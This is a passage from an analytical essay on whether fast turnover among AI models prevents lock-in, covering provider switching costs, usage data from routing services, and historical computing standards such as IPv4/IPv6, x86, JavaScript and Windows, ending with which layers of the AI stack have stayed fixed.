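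Companies that imitate each other can still build different models. The leading open-weight models mix attention and recurrent layers in different ways, and companies short of computation have a strong reason to try unusual designs that save it. DeepSeek, for example, developed GRPO and a compressed form of attention. Distillation through written answers also works between different architectures, because the student is trained only on the teacher's text. DeepSeek used R1's answers to train Qwen and Llama models, which don't share R1's mixture-of-experts design. Someone with a new architecture could therefore use distillation to give it some of the abilities of established models, much as a hybrid can inherit abilities from the transformer it was converted from.

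Copying also spreads a better method quickly once somebody has shown that it works, as happened with reasoning training. But a company that expects only a few months' advantage from a discovery has less reason to spend heavily on risky research, and laboratories busy reproducing the leader's last model have fewer people and chips for anything else. Rapid catch-up could therefore come with too little exploration of unproven methods.

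Rivals can catch up without overtaking the leader. Epoch AI points out in its essay that copying and distillation mainly help a follower catch up, and that only its own innovations give it a chance to lead. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and never by less than four. Kimi K3 is a partial exception, because it scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable for their own work.

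The lead can thus pass back and forth between companies while staying in one country for years. That country's lead is not lock-in as defined here, since it seems to depend more on access to chips and talent than on how hard it is to switch to a better alternative. But four changes of leader between two American companies offer little reassurance to people who worry about which country will have the most capable AI.

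## What it costs to change provider

When rivals match the leader within months, its customers have an alternative. Premise 4 of the argument from turnover is that they can switch at little cost. The cost depends on the customer, who may be a programmer sending single questions to a model, a company that runs its customer support on one, or a person whose AI assistant can read their e-mail.

### Why moving can be easy

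A language model takes in text and returns text, so a program written for one model can often use another after a few small changes. Many providers accept requests in nearly the same format, and routing services handle most of the remaining differences. The leading one, OpenRouter, offers hundreds of models through a single API. It can choose a provider by price or speed and switch to a second model if the first fails. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) concludes that such services lower switching costs. But OpenRouter's customers pay a fee of 5.5 per cent on the credit they buy, so they apparently still find it some trouble to deal with several providers directly.

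Customers can also use several models side by side. According to ComplexDiscovery's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, the delivery company DoorDash uses a program to review its engineers' code, which sends simpler work to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's Fable 5. Other companies leave a provider altogether. The startup Lindy reportedly replaced Anthropic's tools with DeepSeek V4, according to Fortune's *Businesses turn to cheaper Chinese AI models* (2026). These cases show that companies can move, though they are more likely to publicise a successful move than one they gave up.

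### What a customer has to rebuild

The request to the model is usually a small part of what a customer has built.

| What the customer has | What carries over | What the customer must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts (standing instructions to the model) | Most of the wording | Adjustments for the old model's habits |
| A test suite | Questions and correct answers | Checks aimed at the old model's typical errors |
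| A fine-tuned model | The training examples | The training |
| Stored memory | Documents and past conversations, if the provider lets the customer export them | Notes and preferences kept in the provider's own format |
| Tools that the model can operate | The underlying software | Tool descriptions, permissions and limits |
| Security approval | The customer's own rules | Review of the new provider's contract and data handling |
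| Users' attachment | Little | Familiarity with the new model's manner and weaknesses |

Some of these investments make later moves easier. A company with a good test suite can try a new model in an afternoon, while one without it has to learn of the new model's faults from customer complaints. Fine-tuning an open-weight model ties a customer to the model more than to the provider, because the customer can take the adjusted weights to another hosting company. If the model is closed, the adjusted weights normally stay with the provider.

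A company that changes provider has to test what the new model writes and, with particular care, how it uses any tools it has permission to use. A support assistant that can issue refunds, for example, can lose the company money as well as embarrass it.

### Moving a support system

Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support. One of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). A hypothetical company with a system of that size might want to change to a cheaper model from another provider. Apart from the number of exchanges, the figures below are invented.

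| Task | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Change the API calls | 5 |
| Rewrite and tune the prompts | 30 |
| Test the new model on past conversations | 40 |
| Retrain a model that summarises cases | 25 |
| Reconnect the booking and refund tools | 30 |
| Review security and contracts | 20 |
| Run both systems side by side | 30 |
| Total | 180 |

At $800 a person-day, the move costs $144,000. If the old model costs one cent per exchange, the company pays $800 a day for it, and a model that is 40 per cent cheaper saves $320 a day. The company recovers the cost of the move after 450 days, or about 15 months. If it only had to change the API calls, the move would pay for itself in less than two weeks.

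Rivals often catch up within six months, so the old provider may well match the new one's price before the move has paid for itself, which takes fifteen months. Rapid turnover among models can therefore make customers less willing to change provider, because each advantage lasts less time.

Quality matters more than price in this example. Suppose the assistant passes a fifth of its exchanges to human staff, at a cost of $5 each. If the new model cut that share by one percentage point, the company would save another $4,000 a day and recover the cost of switching in 33 days. But if the new model passed on 64 more exchanges a day, or 0.08 per cent of the total, the extra staff cost would cancel the saving on price.

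The company can't easily tell in advance which will happen. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference d between two rates close to p, it needs about 16p(1 − p)/d² exchanges with each model. For a difference of one percentage point, that is 25,600 exchanges per model, which this company handles in less than a day. A business with 800 exchanges a day would need 64 days. For a difference of 0.08 percentage points, even this company would need 100 days. Uncertainty about quality is therefore a switching cost too, and it is higher for small customers.

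A second move would be cheaper if the company kept its tests and wrote its tool connections so that any model could use them. If that cut the work to 60 person-days, the company would recover its costs in five months from the price difference alone. Coding agents could reduce the engineering further, but someone would still have to approve the contract and decide whether to trust the new model with refunds.

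### How developers behave

OpenRouter's records are the best evidence of how developers choose among providers. Demirer and colleagues tracked usage there, measured in tokens, through 2025. Anthropic's share peaked at 50 per cent early in the year, and then Google overtook it, reaching just over 40 per cent by mid-year. From late August, xAI gained ground on both with a cheap coding model, Grok Code Fast 1. The ten models most used in December had about 60 per cent of usage that month, up from 30 per cent in September. None of them had been released as of February.

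Market shares can change this fast without many customers switching. If a market doubles and a new provider wins all the new business, that provider's share goes from zero to half, even though nobody has left an old provider. Something like this seems to have happened with Grok Code Fast 1, since Demirer and colleagues found that its success did not immediately reduce the use of other models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash also appeared to add to total demand.

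New models from Anthropic mostly replaced its own older ones. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash lost very little. Developers changed models almost at once but stayed with the same provider. That could be because changing provider is harder than changing models, or because they preferred Claude for their work. The records don't show which, and only the first reason is a switching cost.

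Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, examined more than 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter usage and measured how long people kept using each model. Most groups of new users left quickly, but a few early groups stayed much longer. About 40 per cent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month. Aubakirova and colleagues call this the "glass slipper" effect and argue that the first model to do a particular job well keeps the users who needed that job done, because they build their software and working habits around it.

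The study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z describes the result as strong lock-in. That goes further than the evidence, because people may stay with a model that suits them even if leaving would be easy. Some former DeepSeek users came back after a month or two, apparently after trying alternatives, so moving in either direction can't have been very hard for them. The retention figures also follow individual models, so a developer who moved from Claude 4 Sonnet to its successor would count as lost even though Anthropic had kept the customer. Loyalty to providers is therefore probably higher than these figures suggest. OpenRouter and a16z both have a commercial interest in this market, but the retention figures are records of use, not survey answers.

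Another way to look for switching costs is to see how customers respond to prices. Several companies often host the same open-weight model, and an OpenRouter customer can move between them without changing the prompts or the tests. Demirer and colleagues estimate that a 10 per cent price cut raises a host's usage by only about 11 per cent in the short run, far less than it would if customers always chose the cheapest host. The hosts are not perfect substitutes, because some are faster or more reliable and some customers may object to a host's rules on data. The estimate also mixes customers' decisions with those of OpenRouter's routing software. Still, it suggests that many developers don't pursue small savings even when moving takes almost no work.

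For developers who use bare models, premise 4 is largely right. They adopt new models within weeks, and a provider that falls behind can quickly lose its share of new business. The evidence is weaker for developers in general, because people who choose OpenRouter are more likely than others to want to switch.

### Large organisations

Demirer and colleagues also had data on companies that use models through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, whose customers are probably larger and better established than OpenRouter's. The share using more than one model in a month rose from about a quarter in mid-2023 to nearly half in mid-2025. But most companies using several models gave one of them more than 90 per cent of their usage, which suggests they were only trying out the others. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so even a company with three models might have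 depended on a single developer. By contrast, Fradkin (2025) found in *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier analysis of OpenRouter, that apps commonly used several models at once.

Better evidence about the cost of moving would come from organisations that were forced to move. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, so the company disabled both models for every customer. The government lifted the restrictions at the end of the month. Anthropic made Fable 5 widely available again, but according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) it restored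 Mythos 5 only to government-approved American organisations.

This was a poor test of switching costs, because Anthropic had released the models only days before. Few customers can have built much around them, and the order did not cover older Claude models. DoorDash's use of Fable 5 after it returned is better evidence. On 6 July, less than a week after the return, one of DoorDash's founders wrote that the company was using the model for difficult code reviews. DoorDash's researchers reported that Fable 5 and Kimi K2.6 together performed better and cost less than the two older Claude models the company had been using. At least one large customer evidently adopted the model quickly, despite the risk of another withdrawal. A company that can send work to two providers is also less exposed if it loses one.

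In February 2026, US President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and gave the Defense Department and other agencies that relied on them six months to phase them out. Anthropic challenged the order in court. The deadline is evidence of how long officials thought switching would take, though the actual time may differ.

### Removing Chinese models from American companies

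In November 2026 the Republican chairmen of two congressional committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, the report warns that removing the models would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. If that is right, switching costs are far higher than developers' behaviour suggests.

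The chairmen's foreword to House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) is more careful. It applies the words "years" and "billions" to foreign technology that has already spread through American networks, such as telephone equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace that equipment. For AI models that companies have adapted and built into other products, the foreword says replacement "can take months of work".

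DoorDash also gave evidence to the committees. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the company had spent at least $5,000 on running each of 25 families of Chinese models. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model, which was part of a larger system, could take up to six months, but said it could stop most of its other uses almost immediately. A company under investigation has a reason to say that it could leave easily, and politicians who want restrictions have a reason to stress dependence. But DoorDash's answer is specific, and it fits the distinction between a bare model and a system built around one.

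Removal could still take years for the country as a whole. According to the foreword, people can download a model, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products, so a company may not know that it uses the model. The committees say, for example, that Cursor's use of Kimi as the base for Composer 2 became public only after an independent developer identified the model. Suppliers may also have to move before their customers can. If a company's support system depended on one supplier's product, and that product depended on another supplier's model, three successive six-month moves would take 18 months, plus the time needed to discover the problem.

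A company that has downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it whatever the developer does, whereas Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 overnight. This protection doesn't extend to future versions. According to the foreword, new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, so a company that wants newer versions may have to accept worse terms or switch to another provider.

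Premise 4 is therefore only partly right for large organisations. They can quickly replace a model used for a simple task. Replacing one that is part of a larger system takes months of work, which a big improvement in quality could justify but a small price cut often could not. Nothing in this evidence suggests that a single company would need years.

### Consumers and personal agents

A person who uses a chatbot for occasional questions can open another one in a minute, and can use both. Switching is harder for some users because they are attached to a particular model. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, amid further protests.

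The protests show that losing a model can matter a great deal to its users. They don't show how many users felt that way, or that attachment keeps people with a provider. It can do so only while the provider preserves what users are attached to. GPT-4o's admirers could not take it to another company, because OpenAI had not released its weights. Once OpenAI withdrew it, they had to get used to a different model wherever they went, so they had less reason than before to stay.

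Personal agents could tie users more strongly to a provider. OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse connect to a user's own accounts and act on the user's behalf. Connecting a new agent to ten accounts might take only an hour, but the agent could take longer to learn what the old one had learned. Suppose an agent makes 20 decisions a day and, after a year with the same user, gets 1 per cent of them wrong. A new agent starts at 5 per cent and improves steadily to 1 per cent over eight weeks. It would make about 22 more mistakes in that time than the old agent would have. A user could tolerate wrong train seats much more easily than wrong bill payments.

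Agents also make it harder to use two providers at once. Someone can ask two chatbots the same question and compare the answers, but two agents that manage the same calendar may accept different invitations for the same evening. The user would have to divide the work between them or give one of them read-only access, and would then learn less about how well a rival would do the whole job.

Much of an agent's information about its user comes from e-mails, calendars and receipts that remain in the user's accounts. A new agent with access to the same accounts could read them and work out many of the same preferences. The old agent could also write a summary for the new one, if its provider allowed that. But a provider that wants to keep its users would have little reason to make such a summary easy to export.

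Premise 4 holds for most consumers who use a chatbot casually, but it is already doubtful for people attached to a particular model's manner. It is unproven for personal agents, because Dots and Muse are only months old and their users have not had time to build up a history that would be hard to leave behind.

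## Fixed standards inside fast-moving computing

AI customers can often change models easily because many providers accept requests in nearly the same format. Such a format is an interface, a fixed set of rules for how two parts of a system work together, which lets people change one part without changing the other. Engineers have replaced almost all the computers and programs of the 1980s, but several interfaces from before 1996 are still in use. Four of them test whether anything can lock in where technology changes fast.

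### TCP/IP and the shortage of addresses

The internet carries data in small packets, following sets of rules called protocols. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet an address, and the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) puts packets in order and resends any that go missing.

TCP/IP itself replaced an earlier protocol. Huston (2026) recounts in *IPv6* that the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, used a protocol with room for only 256 addresses. On 1 January 1983, its operators shut down every machine and restarted it with TCP/IP, whose 32-bit addresses allowed for about 4.3 billion.

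By 1990 engineers were forecasting that an important class of these addresses would run out in 1994. They found ways to use addresses more sparingly and designed a successor, IPv6, with 128-bit addresses. Its full specification came out in December 1998. This time nobody could order everyone to move, because no single organisation ran the internet. IPv6 machines can't communicate directly with machines that use only the older version, IPv4, so a network that adopted IPv6 had to keep running IPv4 until everyone else had moved.

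APNIC's *The IPv6 transition* (2024), an article from the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, reports that IPv6 was no faster or more secure than IPv4, so early adopters paid for a second protocol and gained little. Programmers had no reason to support IPv6 until computers did, computer makers had none until internet providers did, and providers had none until programs used it. This is the excess inertia that Farrell and Saloner described.

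Meanwhile, network address translation (NAT) relieved the shortage of IPv4 addresses. A NAT device lets many computers share one public address and keeps track of which replies belong to which computer. A provider could install it without waiting for anyone else. By late 2024, about 20 billion devices were sharing about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, and the market price of an address had settled at $30 to $40.

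On 28 March 2026, the share of Google's users reaching its services over IPv6 passed half for the first time (Ford, *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority*, 2026). The share was 73 per cent in France and 72 per cent in India, but 10 per cent in Spain and 4 per cent in Egypt. In Brazil, 60 per cent of internet users had adopted IPv6 as of 28 October (Telecompaper, *Brazil achieves milestone as 60% of internet users adopt IPv6*). APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) gives a lower worldwide figure, 42 per cent, probably because APNIC weights each country by its number of internet users.

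IPv6 can look much less common when measured by traffic. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, puts its share at about 10 per cent at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks pass data to one another. That figure may be too low for the internet as a whole, because large video services keep copies of their files inside providers' networks, so much of their traffic never crosses an exchange.

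None of these figures measures how many people have stopped using IPv4. After 28 years, IPv6 is still mostly used alongside IPv4. In 2024 APNIC projected that the last users would get IPv6 in late 2045 if the recent trend continued in a straight line.

### Ossification

NAT devices and firewalls are middleboxes, machines between the sender and the receiver that inspect, block or alter traffic. They cause ossification, in which a protocol becomes hard to change because equipment and software depend on its existing details. A firewall typically blocks traffic it doesn't recognize, so a new protocol may fail even if the computers at both ends support it.

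Google met this problem with QUIC, a protocol it built to do TCP's job faster. In October 2016 it changed one bit in the part of a QUIC packet that middleboxes could read. One brand of firewall had used that part to recognise and block QUIC, which made browsers fall back to TCP. After the change, the firewall let the first packets through and blocked the rest, so browsers didn't fall back and users' connections failed. Google had to undo the change until the manufacturer updated its product.

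Langley, Riddoch and colleagues call the general problem a "deployment impossibility cycle" in *The QUIC Transport Protocol* (2017). A change can't spread widely until middleboxes accept it, but their makers respond only to changes that are already widespread. According to the paper, even simple changes to TCP could take more than a decade to spread.

QUIC avoided much of this by travelling inside packets of UDP, an older protocol that most middleboxes already let through. It also encrypts nearly everything a middlebox might otherwise come to depend on. Google owned the Chrome browser, the YouTube app and the servers they connected to, so it could change both ends itself. By 2017, four years after the first experiments, QUIC carried an estimated 7 per cent of internet traffic. But it still depends on UDP and IP, so its success gives people another reason to keep both.

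### The hourglass model

Drawn as layers, the internet looks like an hourglass, with many applications at the top, many physical networks such as fibre and Wi-Fi at the bottom, and very few protocols in the middle. Akhshabi and Dovrolis built a computer model to explain this shape in *The Evolution of Layered Protocol Stacks Leads to an Hourglass-Shaped Architecture*, a paper first presented in 2011. Each round of the simulation has four steps.

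1. New protocols appear in randomly chosen layers. Each one connects at random to protocols in the layer below, which it will use, and to some in the layer above, which will use it. Protocols in lower layers are more general, so each has more users.
2. Every protocol gets a value. Those in the top layer are worth 1, and any other is worth the total value of the protocols that use it directly.
3. The model identifies rivals. One protocol competes with another in the same layer if it supports at least 60 per cent of the other's users.
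4. A protocol worth much less than its strongest rival will probably disappear, along with anything that relied on it alone.

Let r be a protocol's value divided by that of its strongest rival. The protocol's chance of disappearing in a round is zero if r is 1 or more, and otherwise e^(−r/(1−r)) at the model's standard setting. Suppose five applications, each worth 1, use an established protocol, and some of them also use other protocols.

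| Protocol | Value | r | Chance of disappearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established protocol | 5 | – | 0 |
| Close rival | 4 | 0.8 | 2% |
| Newcomer | 2 | 0.4 | 51% |

Better quality helps the newcomer, but perhaps not enough for it to survive. In a later version of the model, Akhshabi and Dovrolis multiplied each protocol's value by a quality score. If the newcomer scores 1 and the established protocol 0.8, the newcomer has a value of 2 against the established protocol's 4. It still has a 37 per cent chance of disappearing each round. At that rate, it would have about a 1 per cent chance of surviving ten rounds.

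The newcomer does much better if it also attracts applications that don't use the established protocol. With three of these, it would share only two of its five users. That is below the 60 per cent threshold, so the established protocol would no longer threaten it.

The same rules produce the narrow middle. Protocols near the top have few users and rarely share them, so they compete little. Near the bottom, protocols compete for almost the same users, but they have similar values and most survive. In the middle, a protocol has roughly an even chance of gaining each possible user, so luck can give one protocol a large lead over rivals that serve many of the same users.

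Akhshabi and Dovrolis ran the simulation 1,000 times, for 100 rounds each. In about 40 per cent of the runs, the longest-lived protocol in the narrowest layer was still there at the end, while 90 per cent of the others in that layer lasted fewer than 20 rounds. When protocols differed in quality, about 30 per cent of the long-lived ones came from the lower half of the quality range. Dovrolis told Georgia Tech that the survivors were often lower-quality protocols "created early and with just the right set of connections".

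Many new protocols in the layer above could still displace a long-lived protocol if most of them used something else. But when the model made new protocols less likely to succeed in layers where many had already failed, displacing an established one became practically impossible. Akhshabi and Dovrolis think this version is closer to the real internet. They add that TCP and UDP protect IPv4, because few new protocols that could use something else appear in the layer just above it.

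The model divided its audience. Boston University's *Hourglass paper at SIGCOMM ’11* (2011) calls the paper that presented it easily the most discussed in the conference's hallways and reports that detractors thought it failed to reflect reality. One reviewer objected that the researchers knew which answer the model had to produce and could adjust it until it did. Another offered a simpler explanation for IP's dominance, that the internet needs one global addressing system and has little reason to have two. The model also fits IPv6 imperfectly. It would probably have eliminated a little-used protocol with the same uses as IPv4, but IPv6 has grown alongside IPv4. The simulation shows that competition within a layer could entrench a mediocre protocol, but it can't show how often this has happened.

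### x86: new chips for old instructions

An instruction set is the list of operations that a processor can perform for a program. Intel introduced the x86 set with its 8086 chip in 1978, and IBM chose a version of that chip for its personal computer in 1981. Software companies sold programs as x86 instructions, so anyone who bought a different kind of processor needed new versions of their programs.

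In the 1980s and 1990s, rival designs with simpler instructions made it easier to build fast chips. Intel kept its x86 instructions but changed how its chips carried them out. The Pentium Pro, released in 1995, broke each instruction into simpler steps internally, so it gained much of the rivals' advantage and still ran existing programs. As a result, the rivals came little closer to meeting the displacement condition.

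Intel, which created x86, also tried to move its customers to a new instruction set. Its Itanium chips, which went on sale in 2001, ran existing x86 programs slowly. In 2003 its competitor AMD offered an extended version of x86 that ran old programs at full speed and could use far more memory. Intel could not persuade its customers to leave x86 when they had this compatible option, and it adopted AMD's extension the following year.

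Another instruction set, Arm, gained a market in phones, where x86 had little advantage. Phone makers needed chips that used little power, and their customers didn't expect to run old PC programs. Intel later made x86 chips for phones but won little of the market.

Arm then spread to computers. In 2020 Apple began replacing the Intel processors in its Macs with its own Arm chips. A program called Rosetta 2 translated existing x86 software, mostly before it ran, and the new chips were fast enough that many users noticed little loss of speed. Apple made both the computers and their operating system, so it could also tell developers that it would stop making x86 Macs. It finished the switch in 2023.

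Microsoft had a much harder time moving Windows to Arm. In 2012 it released Windows RT, a version for Arm tablets that could not run existing desktop programs, and few people bought it. Later Arm versions included a translator for those programs, but Microsoft could not make independent PC manufacturers abandon x86.

Amazon introduced its own Arm server chips in 2018, and Microsoft and Google followed. Cloud companies write much of their own software, and their customers often use open-source programs that they can recompile for a different chip. In 2026 Arm is well established in the cloud and dominates phones, while most Windows PCs still use x86.

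### JavaScript: new languages that still need it

Brendan Eich wrote the first version of JavaScript for the Netscape web browser in about ten days in May 1995. The rush left some lasting faults. For example, JavaScript classifies "null", its symbol for the absence of an object, as an object. The language's designers later considered correcting this, but existing web pages relied on the faulty behaviour.

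A website's code has to run in its visitors' browsers, and a browser that can't display existing sites will lose its users. Website developers and browser makers therefore each had a reason to keep JavaScript as long as the other did. In 2011 Google introduced an alternative language, Dart, and planned to support it in Chrome. Although Chrome was one of the most popular browsers, websites also had to work in the others, so Google dropped the plan in 2015.

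Almost everything around JavaScript changed in the meantime. Browser makers rewrote the software that runs it, making it many times faster. Developers moved from jQuery's ready-made components to those of AngularJS and React, but all three ran on JavaScript. Many programmers now write in TypeScript, which catches some mistakes before a program runs, but a compiler then translates their code into JavaScript.

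WebAssembly, which the main browsers have supported since 2017, is a more serious alternative. It is a compact set of low-level instructions that compilers can produce from languages such as C++ and Rust. Developers can use it to run demanding programs, such as video editors and games, in a browser without rewriting them in JavaScript. But a WebAssembly program usually needs some JavaScript to change what appears on the page. In 2026 nearly every website uses JavaScript, and WebAssembly mostly works alongside it.

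### Windows and the applications barrier

Microsoft released Windows in 1985, and by the mid-1990s it dominated personal computers. In 1999 the judge in the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft found that an "applications barrier to entry" protected Windows. This was the mutual dependence of users and developers that Evans describes. Windows had more than 70,000 programs. IBM had spent tens of millions of dollars attracting developers to its rival system, OS/2 Warp, but that system had about 2,500 programs at its peak.

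A rival could have most of the popular programs and still be unsuitable for most people. If it has 90 per cent of the programs people need, and the gaps fall at random, someone who needs ten programs has a 35 per cent chance of finding them all (0.9¹⁰), and an office that needs fifty has a chance of about 0.5 per cent. A rival would have to close almost all the gaps or find users who need different programs.

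Web applications lowered the barrier, because the same website works on Windows, a Mac or Linux. Phones avoided the barrier, because nobody expected Apple's iPhone (2007) or the first Android phone (2008) to run Windows programs, and developers wrote new ones for touch screens. By the time Microsoft had a competitive phone system, the barrier worked against Microsoft, because developers already had their customers on iPhones and Android phones. Microsoft eventually gave up on its phone system.

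By 2017 people were using Android more than Windows to go online. Yet Windows still runs most desktop and laptop computers in 2026. Phones ended Windows' dominance of computing as a whole without removing it from the machines where it had become the standard.

### How turnover can strengthen an interface

In all four cases, people kept making new products that depended on the old standard. A website built in 2026 gives browser makers one more reason to support JavaScript, even if its developer used tools that didn't exist two years earlier.

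Suppose that 100 products depend on an interface. Each year developers abandon half of the existing products and launch enough new ones for the total to grow by 20 per cent. If every new product uses the same interface, about 173 products will depend on it after three years, even though seven-eighths of the original 100 will be gone. Someone who looked only at the products would see rapid turnover and miss that the interface had become harder to replace.

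The same turnover can help a rival interface if developers choose it for their new products. If all of them did so from the start, only 7 per cent of products would still use the old interface after three years. If 5 per cent of products were abandoned each year instead of half, with the same growth, about 50 per cent would still use it. Fast turnover therefore strengthens whichever interface new products use. It could strengthen CUDA, Nvidia's platform for programming its GPUs, if developers keep writing new AI software for it.

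### Three ways out

The four cases contain three ways of escaping an entrenched standard.

| Way out | Example | What happened to the old standard |
|---|---|---|
| A new class of device | Arm chips and Android on phones | x86 and Windows kept most PCs |
| A translator | Rosetta 2 for Macs | Apple stopped making x86 Macs |
| One owner orders the move | TCP/IP on the ARPANET | The ARPANET's earlier protocol went out of use |

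A new class of device helps a new standard most when its users don't need the old products. Mobile networks gave IPv6 a similar opportunity. 4G let operators run IPv4 and IPv6 together at no extra cost, and Reliance Jio in India built a large new network around IPv6. Older providers had already paid for IPv4 equipment and wanted to get more use out of it.

Translators are gateway technologies, and may make it easier either to leave a standard or to keep it. Rosetta 2 made it easier to leave x86. NAT, which translates addresses, made it easier to stay with IPv4, and TypeScript's compiler gives programmers a better language while browsers keep running JavaScript.

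The owner of a standard can impose a change only on the products it controls. Apple controlled every Mac, but Google did not control every browser, and Intel could not stop AMD from offering an alternative. Apple also needed a translator, because customers might have refused to buy new Macs that could not run their existing programs.

Independent organisations can sometimes agree on a date for changing a system that nobody owns. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, describe one such change, made in 2019 to the system that turns website names into addresses. Operators stopped using a workaround for servers that mishandled an extension of the system. This took an enormous effort to coordinate, and most users could no longer reach a small number of sites. Yet it was a much smaller change than replacing IPv4, because most servers already supported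 the extension.

### The case that the standards were good

A defender of the turnover argument can reply that these standards lasted partly because they worked well and people could extend them. In *On the Hourglass Model*, Beck (2016) describes the narrow middle of the hourglass as a deliberate design that lets a system support many applications on many kinds of equipment. IP has carried web pages, telephone calls and video over networks that its designers never saw. AMD extended x86, and JavaScript has gained many features since 1995. If people can improve a standard, they may lose little by keeping it.

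This is a good reply to anyone who treats age alone as evidence of harm. The four cases are also a biased sample, because they are famous for having lasted. Computing has dropped many other standards, including Flash, once a common way to show video and games on websites, and several network protocols that competed with IPv4 until the early 1990s. The four cases show that a fast-moving field can have lock-in, but not that most of its standards will last.

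The reply is weaker where people need a change that the standard can't accommodate. Every IP packet begins with a version number, but Thomson and Pauly report that using it to choose between versions failed in practice, and IPv6 needed a separate label on Ethernet, the usual technology for local networks. They conclude that a means of extending a protocol stays reliable only if people use it regularly. This has worked for e-mail, where developers have added new kinds of header (the lines that carry details such as the sender and subject) so often that mail programs generally ignore any they don't recognise.

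Extending a standard is also a much better way to add features than to remove them. JavaScript's designers can add a new function without affecting old pages, but they can't correct how the language classifies null without breaking some of those pages. A harmful early choice could survive in the same way while developers improved everything around it.

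## Which layers of AI have stayed fixed

The standards that lasted in computing sat beneath products that kept changing. If AI has anything similar, it is probably in the layers that models depend on. The table goes down from applications to electricity and ends with two newer interfaces. Ages are as of December 2026 and mostly count from when an option became the usual choice, so they are approximate.

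| Layer | Usual choice and its age | Last replacement | Challengers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Chatbots, 4 years | Under way, as agents take over some tasks | Personal agents |
| Models | The current leader, weeks or months | 2026 | Rivals' next models |
| Training recipe | Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, 4 years | None, but developers added reasoning training in 2024 | Merged stages |
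| Architecture | Transformer, 9 years | Recurrent networks, 2017–18 | Hybrids |
| Pre-training task | Next-token prediction, 6 years | Filling in hidden words, about 2020 | Diffusion |
| Tokenisation | Pieces of words, 10 years | Whole words, about 2016 | Models that read bytes |
| Learning algorithm | Gradient descent with backpropagation, 40 years | None in neural networks | Evolution strategies, local learning rules |
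| Programming language | Python, 10 years | Lua, Matlab and C++, about 2016 | Julia, Mojo |
| Framework | PyTorch, 7 years | TensorFlow, about 2019 | JAX |
| Chip software | CUDA, 19 years | Graphics commands adapted to other calculations, 2007 | AMD's ROCm, Google's and Amazon's software |
| Chips | GPUs, 14 years | General-purpose processors, about 2012 | Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium |
| Chip factories | Contract manufacturers led by TSMC, 39 years | Older light sources for the finest patterns, about 2019 | Samsung, Intel, SMIC |
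| Power | Alternating-current grids, about 130 years | Direct current, early 20th century | Power plants at data centres |
| API format | OpenAI's chat format, 3 years | OpenAI's text-completion format, 2023 | OpenAI's newer format, Anthropic's format |
| Connections to tools | Model Context Protocol, 2 years | Separate connectors for each product | Command-line programs, direct API calls |

Tokenisation splits text into tokens before a model processes it. The usual method starts with single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair that occurs most often, so common words become one token and rare words several. A model that processes bytes (roughly, single letters) directly avoids this step and has access to the spelling of words. But an English token covers about four bytes, so the model would process a sequence about four times as long, and full attention would need about sixteen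 times the computation. Designs such as Meta's Byte Latent Transformer (2024) reduce this computation by grouping bytes inside the network.

Gradient descent adjusts a model's weights in small steps to reduce its error, and backpropagation calculates those steps. Testing each weight separately in a billion-weight model would take a billion runs, while backpropagation needs one pass forwards and one backwards. Evolution strategies instead try random changes to all the weights and favour those that help, which usually takes many more runs than backpropagation.

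The layers in the table don't get steadily older from top to bottom. PyTorch, the software in which most researchers write their networks, became standard after the transformer did. Every layer also looks younger when examined in detail. For example, developers have kept gradient descent but changed the rule that sets the size of each step, and chipmakers release new GPUs about once a year.

### The hardware lottery

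Old layers can influence which new ideas succeed. Hooker calls this the hardware lottery, in which ideas win because they suit the available chips and software. She counts Charles Babbage's analytical engine, a programmable machine he designed in 1837, as an early loser. Nobody built it, partly because Babbage had difficulty making parts precise enough, and engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later. The example is weak because Babbage's idea did not lose to a rival better suited to the tools of the day.

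Neural networks are a much better example. A general-purpose processor works through instructions one after another and exchanges data with its memory through a single channel. Neural networks constantly multiply large grids of numbers, which overloads that channel. In the early 1980s, researchers argued that neural networks needed machines that did many calculations at once. But according to Hooker, most specialised machines then, such as the Connection Machine of 1985, suited programs based on logical rules. The market for neural network chips was too small to pay for them, and general-purpose processors improved so fast that they soon overtook specialised ones.

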